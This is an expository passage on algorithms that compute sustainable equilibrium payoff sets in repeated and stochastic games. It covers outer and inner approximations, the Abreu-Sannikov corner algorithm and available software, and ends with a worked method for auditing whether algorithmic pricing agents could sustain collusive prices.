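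A profile inside the outer set may be far from sustainable. Suppose δ is 0.4 in the two-price game, and the program uses only the directions right, up, left and down, so every stored set is a rectangle. A seller who charges High now needs a promise of at least 5. Starting from the feasible payoffs, the algorithm converges to the square where each payoff is between 2 and 6. This square contains (6, 6), a promise more than large enough to deter both sellers from undercutting. But V* contains only (2, 2) at this discount factor. The unsustainable payoffs survive because they serve as promises for one another. Adding the four diagonal directions also limits the sum of the two payoffs to 8. No promise can then give both sellers 5, and the sets shrink to (2, 2).

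Using more directions reduces the error. Around a circle of radius R, the corners of a polygon with L edges stick out by about Rπ²/(2L²), which is about 0.00095R for L = 72. Abreu and Sannikov apply this formula to a test game from the 2003 paper, in which V* has a radius of about 3. Judd and colleagues had used 72 directions and stopped when the sets changed by less than 0.00001, but the formula gives an error of about 0.003, nearly 300 times that threshold. Reducing the error to about 0.00001 would take at least 1,000 directions. The polygon can therefore nearly stop changing while its error is still much larger than the stopping threshold.

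The formula is only a rough guide because it measures the error of approximating a known circle once, whereas the algorithm carries each round's error into the next. Sharp corners can also produce larger errors than a circle does. With eight directions, the formula gives an error of about 0.15 for a radius of 2, but the false corner (5, 3) in the two-price game lies 0.45 outside V*.

### Certifying payoffs from inside

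The inner approximation uses points instead of edges, storing W as a finite list of payoff profiles and all their weighted averages. The linear programs are the same as before, except that w must be a weighted average of the listed profiles. For each direction, the program keeps the best payoff profile it finds. All these profiles belong to B(W), and so do their weighted averages. If the set of these averages contains W, then W is self-generating, and by the main theorem every profile in W is sustainable.

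Once W has passed this test, the program can apply the inner operator repeatedly to enlarge it. Every new set lies inside V*, because W lies inside V* and B(V*) equals V*. The outer computation can always start from the feasible payoffs, but the inner one has no automatic starting point, so the difficulty is finding a set that passes. A very small set is a poor choice because it may pass the test and never grow, like the single profile (2, 2) in the two-price game. The usual solution is to run the outer computation first, shrink its final set by 2 or 3 percent, and test the result.

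The inner computation also yields strategies, because the program records actions and a continuation payoff for each point it keeps. To trace a path of play from a target v, Yeltekin and colleagues calculate the continuation payoff that v would require for each action profile a, w = (v − (1 − δ)g(a))/δ. If some w lies in the certified set and satisfies the incentive condition, the agents play that a, and w becomes the next target. Otherwise, the agents use a public random draw to choose among stored points that average to v.

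In the two-price game at δ = 0.5, none of the four price combinations can support the target (4.5, 3) without a coin toss. If agent 1 alone undercuts today, the required promise is (3, 6), which lies outside V*. If both charge High, the required promise is (5, 2), which gives agent 2 too little to deter it from undercutting. The agents therefore toss a coin to choose between the profiles that yield (4, 4) and (5, 2), and play the one selected. If an agent deviates, they switch to the punishment from the proof of the main theorem.

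Both approximations are convex by construction, so the method assumes a public draw. Burkov and Chaib-draa offer an outer method that can work without one. It starts with one box around the possible payoffs, repeatedly splits it into smaller boxes, and discards those that cannot contain an equilibrium payoff. They also extract strategies as finite automata, which have a limited number of internal states and a rule for moving between them. An artificial agent with finite memory can run such a strategy.

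The computation does not determine whether a profile can be sustained if it lies inside the outer set but outside the certified inner set. The distance between the two sets bounds the error for the particular game more reliably than the circle formula does. In a duopoly model by Yeltekin and colleagues, in which firms also choose how much capacity to build, the two sets look almost identical. They differ slightly at the upper right, where both firms earn high profits, and this region matters most to an auditor.

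*Value-Set Iteration* (Gan and Majumdar, 2025) studies games in which a coordinator recommends actions to the agents. It shows that if its counterpart of B leaves a set almost unchanged, then for every payoff in the set there are strategies that come close to it and from which no agent can gain more than a small amount by deviating. Agents who ignore small gains may therefore be able to sustain a profile in the gap. But the exact operator must leave the set almost unchanged, and the square at δ = 0.4 fails this condition because one exact application of B removes (6, 6).

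### A set that fails the test

Shrinking the outer set slightly doesn't always produce a self-generating set. Abreu and Sannikov demonstrate this with the following game at δ = 0.6.

| | Agent 2: 1 | Agent 2: 2 | Agent 2: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: 1** | 400, 530 | 0, −400 | 1, 1 |
| **Agent 1: 2** | 1,100, −1,200 | 0, 0 | −400, 0 |
| **Agent 1: 3** | 1, 1 | −1,200, 1,100 | 530, 400 |

V* is a narrow triangle with corners (0, 0), (490, 440) and (440, 490). To produce (440, 490), the agents start in the top-left cell. Agent 1 could gain 700 there by switching to action 2, so its promise must exceed its worst punishment, 0, by at least 700 × 0.4/0.6, or about 466.7. Staying in the top-left cell pays agent 1 only 400, so the promise must include some play of the bottom-right cell, where agent 2 could gain 700 by switching. The corners (440, 490) and (490, 440) therefore depend on each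 other.

First, the outer approximation of such a narrow triangle has false corners beyond its tips, and shrinking it by 2 percent may not remove them. Abreu and Sannikov suggest shrinking a set produced by the inner operator instead. But even the exact V* fails the test when shrunk by 2 percent towards the average of its corners, which moves (0, 0) to (6.2, 6.2) and (440, 490) to (437.4, 486.4).

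Shrinking weakens the worst punishment by 6.2, so agent 1 must be promised 6.2 more. It also lowers the most that the two agents can be promised in total, from 930 to 923.8. Together, these changes reduce agent 2's promise by 12.4. Weighted by δ, this lowers agent 2's payoff by about 7.4, so the most it can get in B(W) is 482.56. The shrunken set contains a profile that gives agent 2 486.4, so the set doesn't generate itself. This remains true when the payoffs or δ change slightly.

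Their repair allows B to be applied several times. Let X be a closed and bounded set, and let Y be the union of B(X), B(B(X)) and so on up to Bᵐ(X), the result of applying B m times. If X lies inside Y, then Y lies inside V*. To prove this, take any profile y in Y.

- If y first appears in a later round k, it belongs to B(Bᵏ⁻¹(X)). Since Bᵏ⁻¹(X) is part of Y and B is monotone, y belongs to B(Y).
- If y appears in the first round, it belongs to B(X). Since X lies inside Y by assumption, y again belongs to B(Y).

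Y is therefore self-generating, and the main theorem applies. With m = 1, the condition is the original test. In the narrow game, the first application of B moves the worst punishment back towards 0 but moves the other two corners away from those of V*. From the second application on, all three corners approach those of V*. The seventh set contains the shrunken triangle, which certifies the triangle and all seven sets.

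The repair works only if B pushes the shrunken set back out, and it doesn't always. As Yeltekin and colleagues point out, B can be discontinuous, so a small change in its input can eliminate most of the cooperation it supports. In the two-price game at exactly δ = 0.5, shrinking V* by 2 percent raises the worst punishment to 2.025. Each seller then needs a promise of 4.025 for both to charge High, but the best equal promise left is 3.985. Joint High prices disappear in the first round and never return, so the repaired test fails too. At δ = 0.51, a promise of about 3.95 is enough, and the same shrunken set passes the original test.

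At δ = 0.5 an auditor can still certify High prices with the two profiles (4, 4) and (2, 2), which need no shrinking. According to Abreu and Sannikov, Judd and colleagues suggest a similar fallback, which is to start the inner computation from the payoffs of simple equilibria in which agents repeat one combination of actions and return to the one-period equilibrium after a deviation. This fallback is useless in the narrow game because the only such equilibrium has payoffs (0, 0), and the inner computation produces no other payoffs from it.

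## Faster algorithms, more agents and changing markets

The linear-programming method searches in every direction for every combination of actions, even when V* has only a few corners. Abreu and Sannikov showed that, with two agents, every corner of V* comes either from repeating one combination of actions forever or from play that leaves at least one agent indifferent between complying and deviating. Their algorithm saves work by computing only points with one of these properties.

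### Where the corners come from

Take a corner v of V*, supported by actions a today and a continuation payoff w in V*. Suppose that a promise of g(a) is enough to deter both agents from deviating from a. Then they could repeat a forever, so g(a) also belongs to V*. The corner v = (1 − δ)g(a) + δw is a weighted average of g(a) and w, and a corner can't lie strictly between two other points of the set. So v, w and g(a) must be the same point.

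If g(a) is too small a promise for at least one agent, then some agent's incentive constraint must bind, meaning that w satisfies it with equality. If both agents strictly preferred to comply, we could move the promise slightly from w towards v. The new promise would still be in V*, because V* is convex, and would still deter both agents. With the same actions today, it would support a profile z a little beyond v on the line from w. Then v would lie strictly between w and z, so it could not be a corner.

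When agent i's constraint binds, its promise equals P_i(V*) + h_i(a)(1 − δ)/δ. In a diagram of the two payoffs this is a straight line, which crosses the boundary of a convex set at most twice. Two agents give two lines, so each combination of actions generates at most four corners. In the two-price game at δ = 0.5, the corners (2, 2) and (4, 4) each come from repeating one combination forever. At the corners (5, 2) and (2, 5), the constraint binds for the seller who charges High.

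The limit is in fact three corners per combination.

- If g(a) is a large enough promise for one agent but not for the other, the other agent's constraint must bind. Otherwise we could again move w towards v without breaking either condition. One line leaves at most two corners.
- If g(a) is too small for both agents, it lies below and to the left of the point q where the two lines meet. Four separate corners would require V* to cross both lines without containing q. Let w be the lowest point of V* on agent 1's vertical line, and x the leftmost point on agent 2's horizontal line. The profile that w supports lies between w and g(a), so a straight line from that profile to x crosses agent 1's line below w. That crossing point is in V* because V* is convex, which contradicts the choice of w.

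V* therefore has at most 3M corners, where M is the number of action combinations. This limit is 12 for the two-price game and 675 for two firms with 15 output levels each. Abreu and Sannikov were not aware of any earlier proof that the number of corners is finite.

### An algorithm that discards points

Their operator R works like B but keeps fewer points. It also takes as input a separate list u of punishments, one for each agent, starting at the minmax payoffs.

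1. Start with the set W of all feasible payoffs.
2. For each combination of actions a, check whether g(a) is a large enough promise when the punishments are u. If so, keep g(a) and nothing else for this combination.
3. Otherwise, take the part of W that deters both agents. Keep only those of its corners at which a constraint binds, and calculate (1 − δ)g(a) + δw for each.
4. Let the new W consist of the profiles kept and all their weighted averages. If the lowest payoff for an agent in the new W is above its entry in u, raise the entry to that payoff. Then repeat from step 2.

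Each round produces at most 4M corners, whereas the limit for B grows by a factor of M every round.

It isn't obvious that this converges to V*. The result about corners applies to V*, not to the larger sets of the early rounds, so R might discard something needed for V*. Milder punishments can also enlarge the result of R, which never happens with B. When punishments are harsh, step 2 may keep a single point, and when they become milder, step 3 may replace that point with several.

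Abreu and Sannikov's proof bounds the sets from above and below. B would keep every profile that R keeps, so after n rounds the set lies inside Bⁿ(W⁰), which shrinks to V*. The lower bound is V(u), the largest bounded set that generates itself when the punishments are fixed at u. V(u) contains V* as long as u is no higher than the true worst punishments, because harsher punishments support more payoffs. The argument about corners also applies to V(u), so R with punishments u leaves V(u) unchanged.

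Suppose W contains V(u) at the start of a round. For fixed punishments, R is monotone in W, so the new W also contains V(u), which contains V*. The lowest payoffs in the new W are then no higher than those in V*, so raising u to them keeps u at or below the true worst punishments. Raising u can only shrink V(u), so the new W still contains V(u). The same argument applies to the next round, so no round removes a point of V*.

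### A market with unequal firms

Abreu and Sannikov illustrate the algorithm with the game from earlier in which two unequal firms each choose a low, medium or high output.

| | Firm 2: L | Firm 2: M | Firm 2: H |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: L** | 16, 9 | 3, 13 | 0, 3 |
| **Firm 1: M** | 21, 1 | 10, 4 | −1, 0 |
| **Firm 1: H** | 9, 0 | 5, −4 | −5, −15 |

The bottom-right cell comes from the published article. The 2012 draft by Abreu and Sannikov has −10 for firm 2 instead of −15, but V* is the same. Even with −10, firm 2 would need a promise of at least 15 at δ = 0.4, and more at δ = 0.3, to produce H when firm 1 also does, but it never earns more than 13.

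The table implies that firm 1's minmax payoff, the most it can secure by itself, is 0, because firm 1 can do no better than 0 when firm 2 produces H. The article's text also mistakenly gives this payoff as 1, the figure cited earlier for this game. Firm 1's worst equilibrium payoff at δ = 0.3 is nevertheless slightly above 1.

Solving for the corners gives the following results, with firm 1's output first.

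| Output today | Whose constraint binds | Corner at δ = 0.3 | Corner at δ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, M | Firm 1 | (7.34, 10.98) | (6.17, 12.02) |
| L, L | Firm 2 at δ = 0.3, neither at δ = 0.4 | (15.56, 9.10) | (16, 9) |
| M, L | Firm 2 | (19.79, 2.80) | (20.13, 2.40) |
| H, M | Firm 2 | (7.86, 0) | (10.15, 0) |
| H, M | Both | (7.34, 0) | (6.17, 0) |
| M, H | Firm 2 | (1.13, 2.80) | (0.43, 2.40) |

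A firm whose constraint binds gets the same payoff as it would by deviating and then receiving its worst punishment. For example, at the corner that starts with M for firm 1 and L for firm 2, firm 2's best deviation earns it 4 today and its worst punishment gives it 0 afterwards, so its payoff at δ = 0.3 is 0.7 × 4 = 2.80.

The last three rows contain the punishments. Firm 2's worst payoff is 0, its minmax. Firm 1's worst payoff is 1.13, and firm 1 strictly prefers to go along with its own punishment. But firm 2 needs a reward for carrying out that punishment, because producing H earns it 4 less than its best reply would.

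### Why the firms must take turns

The first three corners in the table form the frontier, the upper edge of V*. At δ = 0.3 the firms can't stay on the frontier by repeating any one combination of outputs. The natural candidate is for both to produce L, which pays (16, 9), the highest total. Firm 2 could gain 4 by switching to M, so it needs a promise of at least 4 × 0.7/0.3, or 9.33, but it gets only 9 if both firms produce L forever.

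The firms close this gap of a third of a unit by occasionally giving firm 2 a better period. After both produce L, a public draw moves them to (L, M) with a probability of about 12 percent, and otherwise they produce L again. In (L, M) firm 2 earns 13, but firm 1 needs a promise of 17.46 to keep its output low, which is more than the 16 it would get from low output forever. The next draw therefore gives a 45 percent chance of (M, L), where firm 1 earns 21 and firm 2 earns 1. Firm 2 now needs a promise of 7, so the following draw returns both firms to low output with a probability of two thirds and otherwise repeats (M, L).

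The firms repeat this cycle forever, and in the long run they spend about 83 percent of periods at (L, L), 10 percent at (L, M) and 7 percent at (M, L). They need the cycle to sustain frontier profits, though an observer who saw one firm expand while the other held back, and then the reverse, might think collusion had broken down.

At δ = 0.4, firm 2 needs a promise of only 6 to keep its output low, so the payoffs from low output forever become a corner of V*. At the other two frontier corners, the firms still begin with unequal outputs, but each later draw may move them to low output, where they stay. The change happens at δ = 4/13 (about 0.308), where a promise of 9 is exactly enough to keep firm 2's output low.

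Once the algorithm has identified which actions and constraints generate each corner, the corners satisfy a small system of equations that can often be solved exactly. The solution also shows how each corner changes with the payoffs. At δ = 0.4, adding a small amount to firm 1's payoff at (M, H) raises firm 1's payoff under its worst punishment by about 0.88 times that amount. This makes firm 1 harder to deter, which lowers firm 2's best payoff by about 0.11 times the amount added. The firms produce (M, H) only after firm 1 deviates, so misestimating profits in a situation that never arises can change which observed outcomes are sustainable.

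### How much faster

Abreu and Sannikov tested their algorithm on a market from the 2003 paper by Judd and colleagues, with 225 combinations of outputs and δ = 0.8.

| Stopping threshold | Linear programs, 72 directions | Abreu and Sannikov's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 48 rounds, 6 min 51 s | 8 rounds, 0.34 s |
| 2⁻⁵² | 260 rounds, 32 min 16 s | 26 rounds, 1.09 s |

They call the comparison crude because the two programs are in different languages and part of the difference may come from how the programs are written. But a count of operations also suggests that their algorithm is faster. One round takes time proportional to M log M with their algorithm and at least ML² with linear programs in L directions. Linear programs with few directions could be faster in a game with a huge number of actions, but the outer set would be much looser.

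Speed helps an auditor because V* can change abruptly with δ. Computing V* for 1,000 values of δ would take about six minutes at 0.34 seconds each, and nearly five days at 6 minutes 51 seconds each.

### Markets with a changing state

So far the agents have played the same game every period. In many markets, today's decisions change tomorrow's conditions, as when a firm builds a factory, runs down its stock or wins customers who stay. A stochastic game represents these conditions by a state, which affects payoffs and changes between periods depending on the agents' actions and possibly chance. V* then becomes a collection of sets, one for each state, and a promise for tomorrow must come from the set for tomorrow's state.

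The incentive condition also changes. In a repeated game, only the deviation with the highest payoff today needs checking, but in a stochastic game a less profitable deviation may lead to a state where the worst punishment is milder. Yeltekin and colleagues therefore check every deviation separately, comparing compliance to the deviation's payoff today plus the worst punishment in the state it leads to. Otherwise their method follows the linear-programming approach, with outer and inner approximations for each state.

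They apply it to two firms that choose both output and capacity. Each machine lets a firm produce three units per period, and firms can buy machines or, in one version, sell them. A monopolist would settle on two machines and six units, for a profit of 16.8. At δ = 0.8, two firms can sustain an equal split of this outcome, with one machine and a profit of 8.4 each.

Some equilibrium paths to shared monopoly profits are roundabout. On one path, both firms start with no machines, buy five each, then cut back to four and later to one. An observer might mistake the early overcapacity for fierce competition. If the firms can't sell machines, in one equilibrium they keep five each and produce 8.5 units in total instead of six.

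The state can also sustain collusion in place of threats. When δ is 0.4 and machines can't be sold, the only equilibrium payoff for firms with one machine each is half the monopoly profit. A firm with one machine is already producing its maximum of three units, so it can't immediately sell more, however profitable that would be.

In a repeated game V* never shrinks as δ rises, but with states, greater patience can eliminate equilibrium payoffs. Yeltekin and colleagues find states in which the sets of equilibrium payoffs for δ = 0.4 and δ = 0.8 don't overlap. If one firm has three machines and the other none, the larger firm can remain a monopolist forever at δ = 0.4. At δ = 0.8, with a limit of three machines per firm, the other firm always enters eventually. The earlier proof replaces the promise w with a point between w and v, which requires both to belong to the same convex set. It fails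 with states because v belongs to the set for today's state and w to the set for tomorrow's.

With up to three machines per firm, 91 output levels and 36 directions, each round involves more than 19 million linear programs. The outer approximation took 3.2 minutes on 640 processor cores.

Abreu and colleagues' algorithm reduces computation by treating slack and binding constraints differently. For a given direction, state and combination of actions, it calculates two limits on how far the payoffs can extend.

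- **If no constraint binds**, the best promise is the furthest point in the same direction in whichever state comes next. These furthest points depend on one another. The algorithm fixes a plan with one combination of actions per state, solves the resulting linear equations, and improves the plan until no change helps. This is policy iteration.
- **If a constraint binds**, the promise comes from the previous round's sets, as with B. This is value iteration.

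For each combination of actions, the lower of the two limits applies, and the algorithm picks the combination whose lower limit is highest. With a single state, the policy-iteration step gives the payoff from repeating one combination forever. *A "Pencil Sharpening" Algorithm for Two Player Stochastic Games with Perfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov, 2016) describes an earlier version for two agents, which moves one point per state clockwise around the sets until the points trace the sets' boundaries.

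*Supplement to “Algorithms for Stochastic Games with Perfect Monitoring”* (Abreu, Brooks and Sannikov, 2020) gives a small example with two states and δ = 2/3.

| State | Both cooperate | Only agent 1 defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 1 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Right | 3, 3 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The state stays the same with probability 1/3 if the agents take the same action and 1/2 if they take different ones. Cooperation in both states gives each agent 19/11 when play starts in the left state and 25/11 when it starts in the right. Suppose the agents want to shift some payoff to agent 1. In either state, if agent 1 defects while agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 1 more today and agent 2 gets 2 less. This also makes the current state more likely to last, so the agents lose less in total if agent 1 defects in the right state, where payoffs are higher. The algorithm found this and the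 rest of the solution in 0.37 seconds. V* has six corners in the left state and four in the right.

*Solving Stochastic Games* (Mac Dermed and Isbell, 2009) adapts the same idea to multi-agent reinforcement learning. Its method keeps a set of achievable payoff profiles for each situation and combination of actions, instead of the single number that a Q-learner's table has for each situation and action.

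Some newer algorithms, such as Gan and Majumdar's 2025 method, assume a mediator who recommends actions to the agents. *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2024) presents an algorithm for two agents who move in turn. It efficiently approximates the best equilibrium with a mediator to machine precision, even in large games. Tacitly colluding sellers have no mediator, but since a mediator can only add to what agents can sustain alone, the best mediated outcome is an upper limit on what these sellers can achieve.

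### Three or more agents

The limit on the number of corners depends on having two agents. With three, the promises at which an agent's constraint binds form a plane instead of a line. The cross-section where a plane cuts a solid is a polygon with a corner at each edge the plane crosses, and there is no fixed limit on how many edges it can cross.

In their supplement, Abreu and colleagues analyze a three-agent game in which V* has infinitely many corners. The discount factor is 1/2, and only four combinations of actions can occur in equilibrium. One is a one-period Nash equilibrium that gives each agent 4. In each of the others, two agents get 8 and the third gets 0, although it could get 3 by deviating. The worst punishment also gives an agent 3, so the agent who gets 0 will comply only if its continuation payoff is at least 6.

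Each edge of V* that crosses the plane where this agent's promise equals 6 creates a new corner. The new corners create new edges, some of which cross the corresponding planes for the other agents. The computation adds 12 corners per round without end, and they cluster around points such as (5.62, 6.62, 3). No program can list them all, but after five rounds the computed set already looks identical to V*.

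The larger problem is the amount of computing. For two firms, 72 directions cover a circle at five-degree intervals, but adding a third firm means covering a sphere, which takes roughly 1,650 directions at a similar spacing. With 15 output levels per firm, the third firm also raises the number of action combinations from 225 to 3,375. One round then needs over five million linear programs instead of 16,200. Yeltekin and colleagues solved a three-firm version of the capacity game with at most two machines per firm. Each round required almost a billion linear programs, and the outer approximation took 38 minutes on 8,000 cores.

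Policy iteration is also faster with three agents. Abreu and colleagues tested it on a game in which three agents each decide whether to contribute to a common project. Each contribution gives every agent 2 and costs the contributor 3. Their algorithm took about three seconds, compared with 3 minutes 38 seconds for their own implementation of the linear-programming method. A version with fixed search directions took 3.5 seconds, so most of the speedup came from the new operator rather than the choice of directions.

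They also used the method to study three agents with uncertain incomes who help one another through bad periods. If two of them sign a contract to insure each other fully and act jointly towards the third, the pair's worst joint payoff rises from about 0.81 to 1.04, because losing the third agent's help now hurts them less. This weakens the threat that kept the pair sharing with the third agent, so the best outcomes the three can sustain become worse.

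### Private randomization and missing public draws

The algorithms above assume that agents don't randomize privately, but private randomization can make punishments harsher. Suppose an agent earns 1 if it matches its rival's choice between two actions and loses 1 if it doesn't. It can earn 1 against any fixed choice, but can expect only 0 against a rival who picks each action with equal probability. The outer approximation therefore rules out the profiles outside it only for agents who don't randomize privately.

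Allowing such mixed actions complicates the computation. An agent will randomize only if it is indifferent between the actions it might take. The others see which action it took but not the probabilities behind it, so the future payoff promised to it must vary with the action to keep it indifferent. Each combination of actions that might occur needs its own promised payoffs. These are multiplied by the probabilities, which are also unknown, so the problem is no longer a linear program.

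Burkov and Chaib-draa's method, which divides the payoff space into boxes, can handle mixed actions. When mixed actions are allowed, an equilibrium always exists, because every finite one-period game has a Nash equilibrium in mixed actions and the agents can repeat it forever. Burkov and Chaib-draa also cite a result by Kalai and Stanford that matters for software agents with limited memory. For any subgame-perfect equilibrium and any positive tolerance, there are strategies with finitely many internal states that give payoffs within that tolerance of the equilibrium payoffs, and no agent can gain more than the tolerance by deviating from them.

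Two of their three versions also work without a public draw. In the two-price game at δ = 0.5, sellers without a public draw can sustain (4, 4) and (5, 2), but no payoff profile on the line between them. A program that stores only corners or edges also includes the profiles between them. Its outer set remains valid, because removing the draw can only shrink the set of equilibrium payoffs. Its inner set alone no longer guarantees that the payoffs in it can be sustained, because the proof relies on the agents drawing between stored points. Yeltekin and colleagues note that the draw becomes unnecessary when δ is high enough.

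### Available software

The program that accompanies Abreu and Sannikov's article accepts any finite game with two agents and any δ. It displays V*, the actions and constraints behind each corner and, using Mathematica, the exact solution. SGSolve, the package by Abreu and colleagues, also handles games with states. Its graphical interface handles only two agents, but programmers can call routines for three. Both programs assume perfect monitoring, a public draw and no private randomization. Kranz's *Package 'RSGSolve'* documents an R interface to SGSolve, with a build dated May 2026. Kam and Stauber's *HARDPIG* (2014) documents software that uses outer and inner approximations for a policy game in which the state varies continuously.

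Other packages with similar descriptions solve a different problem. The Python package sGameSolver finds stationary or Markov perfect equilibria, in which agents respond only to the current state, not to the history that led to it. The two-price game has no changing state, so its only such equilibrium is Low prices forever. An auditor who relied on sGameSolver would conclude that the sellers can't collude, whatever the discount factor.

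## Auditing a pricing market, step by step

To apply these algorithms, an auditor has to turn a real market into a payoff table, then use the computed sets to draw a conclusion about the sellers. No published audit appears to have done this for deployed AI agents. The closest work is by Sivachandran and Paleja, who use Abreu's condition for a sustainable path to design a penalty that stops Q-learners from learning to retaliate. The example below uses the simulated market from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which Q-learners set prices.

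### From sales records to computed sets

1. **Estimate demand.** The auditor needs to know how much each seller would sell at every combination of prices, including combinations that nobody has charged. The estimate must take rivals' prices into account. Calvano and colleagues cite work showing that pricing programs which ignore competitors underestimate how strongly buyers react to price.
2. **Take costs from the sellers' records.** Economists often infer costs from prices by assuming that each seller maximises its one-period profit. Here that would assume the answer. In the example market, the true cost is 1 and the monopoly price is 1.925, but an auditor who assumed one-period pricing would infer a cost of 1.53 and see no collusion.
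3. **Choose a price grid.** It should run from the lowest price that sellers might charge in a price war to well above the monopoly price. The lowest price matters because it determines how harsh a threat can be.
4. **Fill the payoff table.** For each combination of prices, calculate each seller's profit, its deviation gain and the buyers' surplus.
5. **Choose δ.** A range is safer than a single value, since sellers rarely reveal how they weigh future profit.
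6. **Compute both bounds.** With two sellers and a 15-price grid, Abreu and Sannikov's algorithm takes seconds. QuantEcon, a Python library, uses it by default and needs only the payoff table and δ. That algorithm approaches V* from outside, so the auditor needs a separate inner set to certify a profile.
7. **Place the observed profits.** Average each seller's profit over a stretch in which behaviour is stable, and see which of the two sets contains the resulting profile. If prices are constant, also check whether each seller's profit exceeds its worst punishment by at least h(1 − δ)/δ, because different prices can yield the same profits.

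### Three verdicts

**Not sustainable** means that the profile lies outside the outer set. Rational sellers with this payoff table and this δ could not sustain these profits by threats alone. The auditor has reason to look for an agreement, outside enforcement, agents that don't best-respond, or a mistake in the table. Buyers may be paying too much for any of these reasons, so this result doesn't clear the sellers.

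**Sustainable** means that the profile lies inside the certified inner set. Threats could support the profits, but the computation gives no evidence that they do. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, note that repeated-game theory describes which outcomes can last but doesn't predict which one a given learning process will reach. Showing that threats support the profits requires a separate test of how rivals react to a price cut. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, found pairs of trained agents that earned the same cartel profits, although only one pair would punish a price cut.

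**Undetermined** means that the profile lies inside the outer set but outside the inner set. This result supports no conclusion about the sellers. The auditor can add search directions or try to enlarge the inner set, and should report the gap if it remains.

### The example market

Two sellers each have a unit cost of 1. Buyers choose between the two products and buying nothing, and seller i's share of all potential buyers is

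q_i = e^((2 − p_i)/μ) / [e^((2 − p_1)/μ) + e^((2 − p_2)/μ) + 1], with μ = 0.25.

The 2 is the quality of each product, and the final 1 stands for buying nothing, which has a value of 0. The parameter μ measures how different the products seem to buyers. A lower μ makes them closer substitutes, so a small price cut attracts more customers.

A seller earns (p_i − 1)q_i. Setting the derivative to zero shows that its best price satisfies p_i − 1 = μ/(1 − q_i). If both sellers follow this rule, they reach the one-shot Nash equilibrium. A monopolist who owned both products would also count the sales that each product takes from the other, which changes the rule to p − 1 = μ/(1 − q_1 − q_2).

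| Situation | Own price | Rival's price | Own profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot Nash equilibrium | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.2229 |
| Joint monopoly | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.3375 |
| Best deviation from monopoly | 1.662 | 1.925 | 0.4117 |

If the sellers respond to any undercutting with a permanent return to the Nash price, they can sustain the monopoly price when

δ ≥ (0.4117 − 0.3375)/(0.4117 − 0.2229) = 0.0742/0.1888 ≈ 0.39.

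Calvano and colleagues give a threshold of about 40 percent for the same kind of threat.

A harsher threat works at lower discount factors. Suppose that after a price cut both sellers charge their cost, 1, for one period and then return to the monopoly price. A seller that cuts its price gains 0.0742 in the current period but loses the monopoly profit of 0.3375 in the next, so the threat deters cuts if δ is at least 0.22. The punished seller will also go along with this. It could earn 0.069 by charging more than cost during the punishment, but that would restart the punishment and, at δ = 0.22, cost it 0.22 × 0.3375, or 0.074. This threat therefore works for any δ from 0.22 up to 0.39, a range where the threat of returning to Nash fails.

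The Q-learners could not make this threat, because their grid had 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97. A rival's harshest punishment on this grid is to charge 1.43, and the punished seller's best reply, 1.47, then earns 0.204. That punishment is credible when δ is above about 0.11, since a rival who refuses to carry it out gains less than 0.002 and then becomes the punished seller. With this punishment, both sellers can sustain a price of 1.93, the grid price closest to monopoly, when δ is at least 0.36.

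### Where the set rules something out

The Q-learners in the main experiment used δ = 0.95, which makes (1 − δ)/δ only 0.053. A seller who charges 1.93 therefore needs a promise that exceeds its worst punishment by at least 0.004, and the promise of continued monopoly profits exceeds that punishment by 0.133. V* excludes almost nothing near the symmetric monopoly point, so an auditor who found both sellers there would learn little from the verdict "sustainable". The computation is more informative in three other situations.

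Very unequal splits can fall outside V* even when agents are patient. If one seller charges 1.93 and its rival charges 1.66 in every period, they earn 0.197 and 0.414 respectively. The first seller could secure 0.204 on its own, so the agents cannot sustain this split at any δ. However, an error of 4 percent in the first seller's profit would reverse this conclusion.

Low discount factors also narrow the set, though less than one might expect. The table gives the highest grid price that both sellers can charge in every period when a deviation triggers the worst punishment, 0.204. The collusion index is (π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N), where π is the sellers' average profit and π_N and π_M are the Nash and monopoly profits.

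| δ | Highest common price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.74 | 0.79 |
| 0.30 | 1.85 | 0.97 |
| 0.35 | 1.89 | 0.99 |
| 0.40 | 1.93 | 1.00 |

At δ = 0.2, the sellers might do slightly better by charging different prices, but no equilibrium gives them an average index above 0.83. Sustaining any pair of prices with a higher total profit would require promising the sellers future profits that add up to more than they could ever earn.

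Collusion also becomes harder as the number of sellers grows. The next table uses the same demand and costs. Its thresholds assume a permanent return to the Nash price after a deviation, so meeting them is sufficient but not necessary to sustain the monopoly price.

| Sellers | Nash price | Monopoly price | Sufficient δ | Index reached by Q-learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
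| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.28 | 2.23 | 0.75 | not tested |

With four sellers, a 15-price grid has 50,625 price combinations, so finding all of V* takes a lot of computation. But the monopoly and Nash profiles alone are enough to certify that the sellers can sustain the monopoly outcome.

### What buyers lose

V* contains sellers' profits, which don't determine how well buyers do. With this kind of demand, buyers' surplus per period is μ ln[Σ e^((2 − p_j)/μ) + 1], up to a constant. It is 0.715 at the Nash price and 0.327 at the monopoly price. Moving from the Nash price to the monopoly price therefore raises the sellers' combined profit by 0.229 and lowers buyers' surplus by 0.388.

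Profits fall again when prices rise above the monopoly level. If both sellers charge 2.35, each earns 0.223, the same as at the Nash price of 1.473. The collusion index is zero in both cases, but buyers' surplus is 0.10 instead of 0.715. If the Q-learners' grid extended up to 2.35, threats could keep both sellers at that price at δ = 0.95. An auditor who looked only at profits could not tell this market from a competitive one. Sivachandran and Paleja avoid this problem by defining a strategy profile as collusive only if it also leaves a third party worse off than the one-shot equilibrium would.

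To find the sustainable outcome that is worst for buyers, the auditor can add the buyers to the game as an extra agent that has only one action and receives the buyers' surplus as its payoff. This agent can't deviate, so the incentive conditions don't change. Each profile now includes the buyers' surplus, and one more linear program finds its minimum. No equilibrium can give buyers less than the minimum over the outer set, and the sellers can certainly sustain an outcome that gives buyers the minimum over the inner set.

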